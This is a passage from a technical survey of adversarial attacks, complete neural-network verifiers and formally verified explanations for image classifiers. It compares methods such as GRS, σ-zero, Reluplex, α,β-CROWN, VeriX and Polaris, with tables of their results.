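The 2026 paper combines the two ideas in an attack called GRS. At each step, GRS tries swapping some of its changed pixels for others, favouring pixels that rank high by gradient but not always choosing the top ones. It sets the new pixels to the extreme colours given by the signs of the gradient, runs the network, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. In tests on 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and five ImageNet networks, GRS was within one percentage point of sparse-AutoAttack or stronger in 17 of 18 cases, and significantly stronger in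 eight. It uses 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes, less than half the maximum for sparse-AutoAttack.

The rule for keeping a change had by far the largest effect. When GRS kept every proposal, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. PyCT has no such rule and continues from any input that opens a new path, whether or not the original label's lead has shrunk. Ranking its formulas by that lead might be an easy way to improve it.

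These results also make solvers harder to justify. The usual argument for them is that gradients can vanish or mislead. This is true, but random search already makes up for much of that weakness with little computation. A concolic tool would have to find attacks that both gradient-based methods and random search miss.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies runs a concolic tool and a modern gradient-based attack on the same network and images with the same limit on pixel changes. DeepCheck's test on a single image of a 3 comes closest.

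Hong and colleagues used PyCT to attack ResNet18 and VGG16 by changing one colour value per image, which took an average of 500 and 439 seconds respectively, including failures. σ-zero took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds on CIFAR-10 networks. It ran on a far more powerful machine, with a data-centre graphics processor instead of a desktop computer, but that may not account for the whole difference. PyCT looks much more successful, however. It changed 85% of ResNet18's labels by altering one value, while σ-zero needed to alter a median of five on an undefended ResNet-18 for ImageNet. Both figures can be right, because the datasets differ and σ-zero does not always find the smallest attack. Running both tools on Hong and colleagues' 100 images would show whether PyCT's solver finds attacks that a gradient-based method misses.

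Changing one colour value leaves only 256 levels to try, but a whole colour pixel has almost 17 million possible values, and a pair of pixels has far more. Exact knowledge of the linear regions could save a lot of work in these larger searches, and a comparison at that scale would be the most informative.

The last table compares the methods. For FGSM, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack, it lists the model sizes from the comparisons above, but all three also run on much larger networks.

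| Method | Access needed | What it limits or minimises | Cost per image | Largest model tested | Meaning of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient | Largest change to a feature | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | DeepCheck's digit network, 8,180 parameters | Nothing proved |
| PGD | Gradient | Largest change to a feature | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step | Not in these comparisons | Nothing proved |
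| JSMA | Gradient of every score | Number of pixels | 1 forward and 2 or more backward passes per round | Convolutional network for CIFAR-10 | Nothing proved |
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradient | Any of the three distances | Often thousands of passes | Convolutional network for CIFAR-10 | Nothing proved |
| L0-TRE | Outputs | Number of pixels | Thousands of forward passes, in a few batches | VGG-19, about 144 million parameters, on one image | A lower bound, unreliable with more than two labels |
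| σ-zero | Gradient | Number of colour values | 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes | At least 36 million parameters (WideResNet-28-10) | Nothing proved |
| GRS | Gradient | Number of pixels | 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes | At least 25 million parameters (ResNet-50) | Nothing proved |
| DeepCheck | All weights | Number of pixels, on the original path | One solver query per choice of pixels and target label | Digit network, 8,180 parameters | No such attack on that path with those pixels |
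| PyCT | All weights | Number of features | 272 to 500 seconds on average for one colour value | VGG16, 15 million parameters | Nothing proved, unless exact formulas covered every path |

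## Exact solvers as a measure of what attacks miss

When a gradient-based attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or the attack has missed one. A complete solver can distinguish these cases because, given enough time, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof of robustness for every input. Researchers have therefore used complete solvers to measure how good the attacks are.

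### How a solver covers every path

Take the two-input network again, with score A = ReLU(x1), score B = 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.5) + 0.2, and the original input x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.3. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.3. The first unit's total then lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so the unit is always on. The second unit's total lies between −0.5 and 0.1, so its state is undecided. That leaves two cases:

- If the second unit is off, B is 0.2 and A is at least 0.3, so there is no attack.
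- If it is on, B can reach 0.5 while A falls to 0.3, so there is an attack.

Each case is a linear programme, and the "off" case covers the path that DeepCheck follows. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), *Reluplex* works by case splits like this one. So does its successor, Marabou.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each undecided unit a variable a that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If the unit's total z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

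y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z.

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem back into a single linear programme. This relaxed version allows everything the real unit can do and some things it can't, so if it contains no adversarial example, none exists on any path. Any example it does contain may be spurious. At x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.3, setting a to ½ lets the second unit output 0.05, which raises B to 0.35, above A. The real unit is off there and B is only 0.2, so the solver has to split the problem into a = 0 and a = 1.

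Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. Good bounds often make splitting unnecessary. For example, if each input may change by only 0.24, the second unit is still undecided, but B is at most 0.32 and A is at least 0.36, which proves robustness on both paths at once. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that the method also works for networks with smooth functions if suitable bounds are available.

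PyCT also leaves the original path, but each solver call finds at most one new path, and PyCT computes no bounds that would let it discard the others. The difference is large in practice. Tjeng and colleagues analysed an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1. On average, bounds fixed all but 121 of the units as active or inactive and ruled out between six and seven of the nine wrong labels. The remaining units allow about 10³⁶ combinations, but the solver examined an average of two subproblems per image, and none for at least half of the images.

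Running time depends more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. The 4,804-unit network took 3.5 seconds per image. A network with the same design, trained by a different method, had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds. A third network had only 500 units, but 298 were undecided, and the solver ran out of time on about 16% of the images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, it ran out of time on only 0.31%. All these networks had been trained to resist attacks, and some of the training methods also tighten the bounds.

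### How close attacks come to the true minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how far Carlini and Wagner's attack is from the best possible one. They trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and a second version hardened by training on adversarial examples. They tried to get each of ten test images misclassified as each of the nine wrong labels, which gives 90 cases per setting.

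For each case, the attack supplied a first adversarial example. Reluplex then looked for a closer one by binary search: it checked whether any adversarial example existed within a given distance, and the researchers halved the remaining range until it was below 0.001. The table covers the searches that finished. (L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.)

| Network and distance | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Proved minimum | Average reduction |
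|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Hardened, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Hardened, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The second row covers too few cases to mean much. The first row may not be typical, because the searches that finished were mostly those where the attack had already found a close example. The attack's average distance over all 90 cases was 0.063. Counting the unfinished searches at the best distance they had reached gives a reduction of 6.0%, but that figure is a lower bound because those searches might have found closer examples.

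Some misses were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's example, and for an image of a 9 on the hardened network the gap was between 21% and 47%. Carlini and colleagues traced this to gradient descent starting in the wrong direction and ending in a poorer local minimum. When they moved the starting point a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent reached it. Random steps did not help much, so the random starts that solve the two-input example do not fix the problem in general.

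The error made little difference to the conclusion about adversarial training. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the proved minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3, but only the solver could show that the improvement also holds against future attacks. Adversarial training reduced robustness in seven of the 35 cases.

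### How many vulnerable images an attack misses

Tjeng and colleagues instead measured how many images have an adversarial example that PGD doesn't find, given a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. For five MNIST networks, their solver determined whether each test image has an adversarial example within that limit. The error rates count images that the network gets wrong either before or after an attack. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any change.

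| Network | Limit per pixel | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 400 units | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 71 of 572 (12%) |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 of 249 (11%) |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 of 645 (18%) |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 of 1,439 (21%) |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 of 2,285 (43%) |

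The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, as well as for those in the last column. PGD was far more likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example was only just within the limit. This fits the results of Carlini and colleagues, since an attack that overshoots the minimum distance by a tenth will fail on exactly those images. The same attack would therefore probably succeed on many of the missed images if the limit were slightly larger.

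Incomplete verifiers, which compute bounds but never split, underestimate the minimum adversarial distance by more than attacks overestimate it. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best distance these verifiers could guarantee under the L-infinity measure was less than half the true minimum. A developer who has an attack and an incomplete verifier, but no complete solver, can expect the true minimum to be closer to the attack's result, at least on small networks like these.

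Both attacks and the searches for what they miss have improved since 2017. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced BaB-Attack in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. It searches over activation patterns instead of moving an input along the gradient. They tested it on hard instances, which Zhang described in a talk on the attack as inputs that no verifier can prove robust and that survive both AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for some of these inputs, faster and more often than a general mixed-integer solver did.

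That proves that even very thorough gradient attacks miss some adversarial inputs. It doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers selected only inputs on which other methods had failed.

### Attacking one linear region after another

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) describes the attack most similar to DeepCheck's same-path attack. Within one linear region, finding the nearest input with a different label is a small convex optimisation problem that a solver can solve exactly. DeepCheck solves this kind of problem only in the original image's region, while Croce and Hein solve it in one region after another and keep the nearest adversarial input they find.

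*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a follow-up, illustrates the sequence with an attack that starts from an image with a different label and moves along the straight line to the original to find a first adversarial example. The attack then moves through a series of adversarial images towards one closer to the original.

In the two-input network, moving to the neighbouring region cuts the largest change needed from just over 0.4 to just over 0.25, the true minimum.

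Croce and Hein's attack found closer adversarial examples than Carlini and Wagner's in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. This is about the average gap measured with Reluplex, though on different networks, so searching by region plausibly finds much of the improvement that gradient descent misses. However, the attack visits only some of the regions and can't prove that it has found the closest adversarial example.

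The follow-up also contains pairs of images that look quite different but lie in the same linear region. This is compatible with the short distances to the nearest boundary that Hanin and Rolnick reported, since a region can be narrow in one direction and long in another. This helps explain how DeepCheck could change a pixel drastically without leaving the path.

### Proofs against few-pixel changes

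The studies above limit the size of each change. Limiting the number of changed pixels is a different problem because the solver has to consider every possible choice of pixels, and an MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, avoids checking them one by one. To prove that no change to t pixels can alter the label, it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose blocks of pixels so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block.
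2. For each block, let all its pixels take any value at once, and have an L-infinity verifier try to prove that the label stays the same.
3. If the proof fails, cover the block with smaller blocks and repeat.
4. When a block has shrunk to t pixels, use a mixed-integer solver to settle it.

For four pixels a, b, c and d and t = 2, the three blocks abc, abd and bcd contain all six pairs. The savings grow with block size. A block of 28 pixels contains 378 pairs, so covering all 306,936 pairs in an MNIST image takes at least 812 such blocks.

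However, step 2 tries to prove more than necessary, namely that all the pixels in the block can change together. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which handles harder cases than Calzone. Both can use any L-infinity verifier, so they benefit whenever those verifiers improve.

Deng and colleagues compared their own FocusBranch with CoVerD and an extension of CoVerD on 740 cases in which up to five pixels could change, with a limit of half an hour per case. CoVerD proved 100 cases, the extension 375 and FocusBranch 641. FocusBranch can also use partial information about where the changes are, for example that at least two of the five altered pixels lie in a certain group.

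The FocusBranch experiment also tests σ-zero, the few-pixel gradient attack from 2024, although the paper does not present it that way. σ-zero ran first, and FocusBranch attempted a proof only where σ-zero had found no adversarial example within the limit. The experiment used 11 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 100 images per network, which gave 1,058 correctly classified cases. At a limit of three pixels, σ-zero found an adversarial example in 118 of these cases, and FocusBranch proved that none exists in the other 940, so σ-zero did not miss any case where an attack was possible.

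At four pixels, FocusBranch left ten of 849 cases unproved, so σ-zero missed at most ten. At five pixels, FocusBranch left 99 of 740 unproved, but many of those may just have taken too long to prove.

This is strong evidence that a solver will find little that a good gradient attack misses when only a few pixels may change, at least on small networks. The 11 networks have at most 4,504 neurons, and five had been trained against few-pixel attacks. The test also checks only whether σ-zero found an attack within the limit, not whether it found the one with the fewest pixels.

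### What verifiers could solve in 2026

Teams that build neural network verifiers compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track. It combines branch and bound with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor.

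The table gives some of its results and the number of counterexamples found by SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then tries to prove the property from bounds without splitting.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 38 |
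| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 100–35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | 60 | 14 | 45 | 0 |

The first row contains the networks for which Katz and colleagues built Reluplex. Their solver took from seconds to days per problem and never finished some. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. One of the three was Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, which its developers produced in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

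A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify here too. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but left 77 problems unresolved on Vision Transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

A simple attack seems able to find most counterexamples. On the 16 sets where SuperSimple solved at least one problem, it found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. About three quarters of the difference comes from the two artificial tests in the last rows of the table. SAT ReLU translates logic puzzles into networks, much as the proof of NP-completeness does, and SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them. Without these two sets, the totals are 973 and 992. One set of sentence classifiers contributes 662 to each total. Without that set as well, SuperSimple found 311 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 330, so SuperSimple found 94% as many.

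These figures can't include counterexamples that neither tool found, so they may make PGD look better than it is. On the other hand, some sets exclude problems that PGD could solve. The set for the Vision Transformers leaves out images on which PGD had succeeded with 1,000 restarts, and no tool found a counterexample among the 200 that remained.

Complete verifiers also rely on attacks. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, tries a fixed number of sample inputs before it attempts a proof. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a verifier that runs the network on the inputs that gave the worst value in the relaxed problem. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that first explores the branches most likely to contain a counterexample. PyCT could use this idea, since it already has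 to decide which formula to solve next.

The competition's proofs are less trustworthy than its counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool refutes it. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 Vision Transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner. This may be a real advance or a bug that this set can't expose because it contains few or no counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track, and even α,β-CROWN gave one, on SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

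### Proofs about real numbers and code that rounds

A correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that people run. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a limited number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the program subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. The order of the operations would therefore determine whether a ReLU unit that sums these three terms is on or off.

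Rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller, but the safety margin in some proofs is much smaller too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that a complete verifier wrongly declares robust. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

Jia and Rinard's attack on complete verifiers started from artificial images, so it left open whether natural images are also at risk. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that they are, by finding adversarial examples for some unaltered test images within the distance certified as safe. Such failures matter most when someone is deliberately looking for them, since an input is unlikely to fall in such a narrow gap by accident.

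The 2026 competition changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the input limits, so one tool could prove a property and another could refute it, both correctly under the rules. Now the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.

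Rounding can undermine DeepCheck's "unsatisfiable" answers in the same way. One remedy is to allow for rounding in the bounds, as the verifier PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another is to verify the code itself, which is again a program analysis problem.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes this second route. It expands NeuroCodeBench, a collection of neural networks written in plain C, and uses it to test general software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic exactly. The approach works in principle, but existing tools can't yet handle networks of realistic size. The benchmark has already made them more reliable, and most of the leading software verifiers now give far fewer wrong answers on it, or none. They still lack methods designed for neural network code and built-in support for C's mathematical functions. To meet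 both needs, the researchers plan to adapt linear bounds and branch-and-bound search to floating-point arithmetic.

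## Tests of whether the attributions explain the decision

People may want an attribution to give a plausible-looking picture, predict which features can flip the label, or identify a set of features that is enough to determine the decision. A method can do well at one of these and badly at the others.

Gopinath and colleagues saw in their pictures that DeepCheck's top pixels trace the digit, which is evidence that the attributions are plausible. They also found that 57% of the attackable pixels were in the top 10% by coi, which is evidence about which pixels can flip the label. Neither result shows that the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the decision, because the researchers never held those pixels fixed while changing the rest.

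Path coefficients equal partial derivatives, so published tests of gradient attributions apply to DeepCheck's scores too.

### Whether the pictures depend on the network

Attributions that explain what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the attributions with the originals after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images, so its attributions should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

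The two tests used a large ImageNet network and small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The plain gradient passed both. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same pictures with random weights as with trained ones.

For gradient times input, which is DeepCheck's coi, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When signs were ignored, the scores stayed similar to the originals, and a bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

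For example, suppose 150 of an image's 784 pixels are inked, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The 634 black pixels score zero both times. If we rank the scores by absolute value, every inked pixel ranks above every black one in both rankings, so the rankings have a correlation of about 0.985. If we keep the signs, the correlation is zero on average. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that the input's structure dominates the product, especially when most of the input is zero.

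DeepCheck's pictures use the signed scores, but coi's top pixels would still lie on the digit if the weights were random. If the inked pixels were equally bright, two random networks would share only about ten of their top 39 pixels, yet both pictures would look like sensible explanations. The pictures for abs and co are better evidence about the network, even though they trace the digits less closely.

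According to the review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, only two of the methods tested in 2018 fully passed. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When an image contains a single object, a good attribution for a trained network and a poor one for a random network may both highlight that object. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The attributions highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

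The same design would work for coi. If a network is trained to name the left of two digits, coi scores should be higher on the left digit, whereas with random weights the high scores would be spread over both.

Passing either version is weak evidence that an attribution explains the decision. The plain gradient passes, but in the two-input network from the discussion of proofs it gives x2 a score of zero, although x2 can flip the label. Low similarity in the random-weights test shows only that the picture depends on the weights, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the test to a new image model, takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

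### Whether a score predicts the effect of a change

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about SHAP and integrated gradients does not cover abs or co, because path coefficients do not generally add up to a difference between two outputs. In a network with biases, the theorem does not generally cover coi either.

The plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. To test it and other methods on changes of a practical size, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. From these outputs they determined whether raising the feature gives a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer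 both questions from the attributions alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to random guessing, including plain gradients on MNIST networks with 99% accuracy.

The gradient is exact inside a linear region, so it probably fails on images because a change of up to 10% often crosses into other regions. The measurement may also contribute to the failure. The researchers sampled only ten pixels per image, and changes below 1% ran into rounding problems and did not move the output at all. If many of the sampled pixels hardly affect the output, the "correct" answers for them may be partly noise.

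These results don't necessarily contradict coi's success at finding attackable pixels, or the PyCT experiments, where pixels chosen by SHAP worked far better than random ones. Those experiments tested which pixels can flip a label when the change may be large, and simply preferring inked pixels helps with that. An attribution can therefore help choose which pixels to attack and still predict the effect of a moderate change poorly.

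Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on altered inputs instead, though the number of trials needed grows with the number of features changed together. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the question is whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, they estimate roughly 20,000 trials. On a ReLU network, following one pixel through all its execution paths would give an exact answer.

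When features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do, two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each network, stay the same across them, and put every pair of features in order all at once. DeepCheck's rankings describe one trained network, so they may be a poor guide to how another equally accurate network recognises a 3.

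### Features that are enough for the decision

For a given input and limit ε, a set of features is sufficient if the label cannot change while those features keep their original values and every other feature changes by at most ε. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. An input can have several minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest sufficient set.

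In the two-input network, score A is ReLU(x1) and score B is 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.5) + 0.2. At x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.3 the label is A. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the label at A whatever values from 0 to 1 the other features take. Fixing only x1 is not sufficient, because moving x2 to 0.7 changes the label to B. Fixing only x2 is not sufficient either, because moving x1 to 0.1 also changes the label to B. Both features are needed, although x2 has a coefficient of zero in both scores at this input.

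Smaller limits give different answers:

| Limit ε | Minimal sufficient sets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The empty set | No permitted change gives label B |
| 0.3 | x1 alone, or x2 alone | Label B requires changing both inputs |
| 0.35 | x2 alone | Raising x2 to 0.65 gives label B, but lowering x1 to 0.25 does not |
| 1 | x1 and x2 together | Changing either input alone can give label B |

At a limit of 0.35, the only feature that has to stay fixed is the one to which DeepCheck gives a score of zero.

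Attacks provide partial information about sufficient sets. If changing one pixel can flip the label, every sufficient set must contain that pixel. If changing two pixels together can flip it, every sufficient set must contain at least one of them. DeepCheck found 47 pixels that can each flip the label of its image of a 7, so any set that suffices when the other pixels can take any value has at least 47 pixels. Proving that a set is sufficient requires more than a list of attacks, because a solver must cover every execution path the free pixels allow.

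### VeriX

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute minimal sufficient sets with the complete verifier Marabou. For an MNIST image, the method works as follows:

1. Reverse each pixel's brightness in turn, and rank the pixels by how much the network's confidence falls, starting with the smallest fall.
2. Take the next pixel in the ranking. Ask the verifier whether the label can change when this pixel and all the pixels released so far vary by up to ε.
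3. If the label cannot change, release the pixel.
4. If it can, keep the pixel in the explanation and save the verifier's counterexample.
5. Continue until every pixel has been through the check.

The explanation is minimal because the group of released pixels only grows. If releasing a pixel could change the label early in the search, releasing it could still change the label at the end. If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, that pixel stays in the explanation, which is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

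The main MNIST network was fully connected and had an accuracy of 92%, the same as DeepCheck's. At a limit of 5%, its explanations contained 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds each. With a random order instead of the ranking from step 1, the average rose to 294 pixels. For colour images of traffic signs, with 1,024 pixels and a limit of only 0.5%, the averages were 357 pixels and 854 seconds.

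Many of the pixels in the MNIST explanations lie in the background. Wu and colleagues explain that the network uses the absence of ink to rule out other digits. For example, the absence of a stroke on the left distinguishes a 2 from a 0. Gopinath and colleagues treated it as a good sign that the pixels DeepCheck marked as important for a 3 avoid the background, but an explanation without background pixels may omit part of what the network needs. VeriX reverses MNIST pixels in step 1 because setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing, and coi has the same problem with black pixels.

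The size of an explanation means little without the limit on how much the input may change. For one image of a 0, the network was robust to changes of 1%, so the explanation contained no pixels. Larger limits added more pixels to the explanation.

Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with two faster methods, LIME and Anchors, which select parts of an image without a formal guarantee. On MNIST, LIME produced explanations of 433 pixels in 9 seconds, and Anchors produced explanations of 495 pixels in 13 seconds. When they replaced the rest of each image with parts of other images, the network's label stayed the same through 1,000 replacements for only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations on MNIST. The same table lists VeriX as 100% robust, but its guarantee covers pixel changes of at most 5%, and a replaced background can change a pixel from black to white. A fair comparison would have tested VeriX's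 explanations on the same backgrounds.

Running times rise steeply with the network. The next table gives averages at a limit of 3%:

| Network | Verification | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Complete | 2.7 minutes |
| MNIST, larger fully connected | Complete | 10 minutes |
| MNIST, convolutional | Complete | 83 minutes |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | Complete | 3.6 hours |
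| MNIST, 50,960 ReLU units | Bounds only | 31 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 106,416 ReLU units | Bounds only | 2.4 hours |

Using bounds without splitting makes the checks feasible on the large networks but leaves more of them undecided. On the small MNIST network at a limit of 5%, it increased the average explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels.

### Faster methods for larger networks

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which improves the ranking and reduces the number of checks. For each pixel, VeriX+ computes a guaranteed lower bound on the label's score when that pixel alone varies by up to ε, and it tries to release the pixels with the highest bounds first. It tries to release half of the pixels at once and splits a group only when the check fails. For 784 pixels this takes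 between 2 and 1,567 checks, compared with 784 for one pixel at a time, so it saves checks when large groups of pixels are irrelevant.

VeriX+ reduced the size of explanations by 38% on the traffic signs and the time needed to compute them by 90% on MNIST. Wu and colleagues also found that the size of an explanation can help detect predictions that may be wrong and images that are unlike the training data.

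*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the checks by replacing the network with a much smaller abstract version, built so that any set that suffices for it also suffices for the original. The method then refines the small network step by step until the set is also minimal. A user can stop early with a sufficient set that is larger than necessary.

On large networks, the main difficulty is that checks run out of time. When the check on a pixel times out, VeriX adds that pixel to the explanation without distinguishing it from pixels that can change the label. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents a tool, FaVeX, that labels a feature "counterfactual" if the verifier finds a label change and "unknown" if the verifier runs out of time. Unknown features can still vary in later checks, which makes label changes easier to find.

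The FaVeX paper gives the example of a small classifier that uses nine features from breast cancer records. The standard method gives the explanation x6, x7 and x9, but only x6 has a proven counterexample. FaVeX finds counterexamples for x6, x8 and x9 and lists x7 as unknown. Its explanation is larger, but the user can see which features have been shown to matter.

On an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLU units and a limit of 0.25, the standard explanation covers a large part of the image. The counterfactual pixels cover only a small part and show a recognisable change from one digit to another. The network is much larger than any VeriX handled, but it came from research on training networks to be easy to verify. Most pixels might remain unknown on an ordinary network of that size.

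### Corrections that reverse a decision

Someone whose mortgage application fails may care less about which features were sufficient than about what to change. Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh (2018) compute such changes, called corrections, in *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections*. A correction should be minimal (close to the original input), stable (inputs near the corrected one also succeed) and symbolic (it describes a range of successful inputs). In the two-input network, if B is the desired label and x1 stays at 0.6, the range "x2 above 0.633" is a symbolic correction.

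Their tool, Polaris, combines a gradient-based attack with linear programming:

1. Choose which features may change, such as the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and the interest rate.
2. Use a version of FGSM that changes one feature at a time to find a first successful input.
3. Write down the linear conditions for sharing that input's activation pattern and getting the desired label.
4. Switch one ReLU unit at a time to find neighbouring regions, and keep those connected through successful inputs on the shared boundary. Stop after a set number of regions.
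5. Fit a simple shape, such as a triangle or a box, inside the regions found and enlarge it as far as possible.

Step 3 uses the same kinds of conditions as DeepCheck's attack query, but Polaris keeps the whole set of solutions. The researchers tested it on 100 rejected inputs for each of three networks:

| Decision | ReLU units | Input features | Corrections found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
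| Whether an applicant will repay a mortgage | 1,000 | 21 | 85 | 20 minutes |
| Whether a solver can prove a theorem efficiently | 800 | 51 | 81 | 2 minutes |
| Whether a drawing matches a standard cat | 4,096 | 512 | 75 | 13 minutes |

Less than 2% of the time went into solving the linear programmes. Most of it went into setting them up through a slow Python interface, so a better implementation could be much faster. Every input in a reported correction provably gets the desired label, but Polaris may miss a closer correction or find none when one exists.

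The typical mortgage correction was equivalent to lowering the debt-to-income ratio by about 20 percentage points, which is a large change for an applicant to make. The network flags 90% of the applicants who default, but only 6% of those it flags do default. A correction therefore shows a rejected applicant what would change the network's decision, but not whether the rejection was justified.

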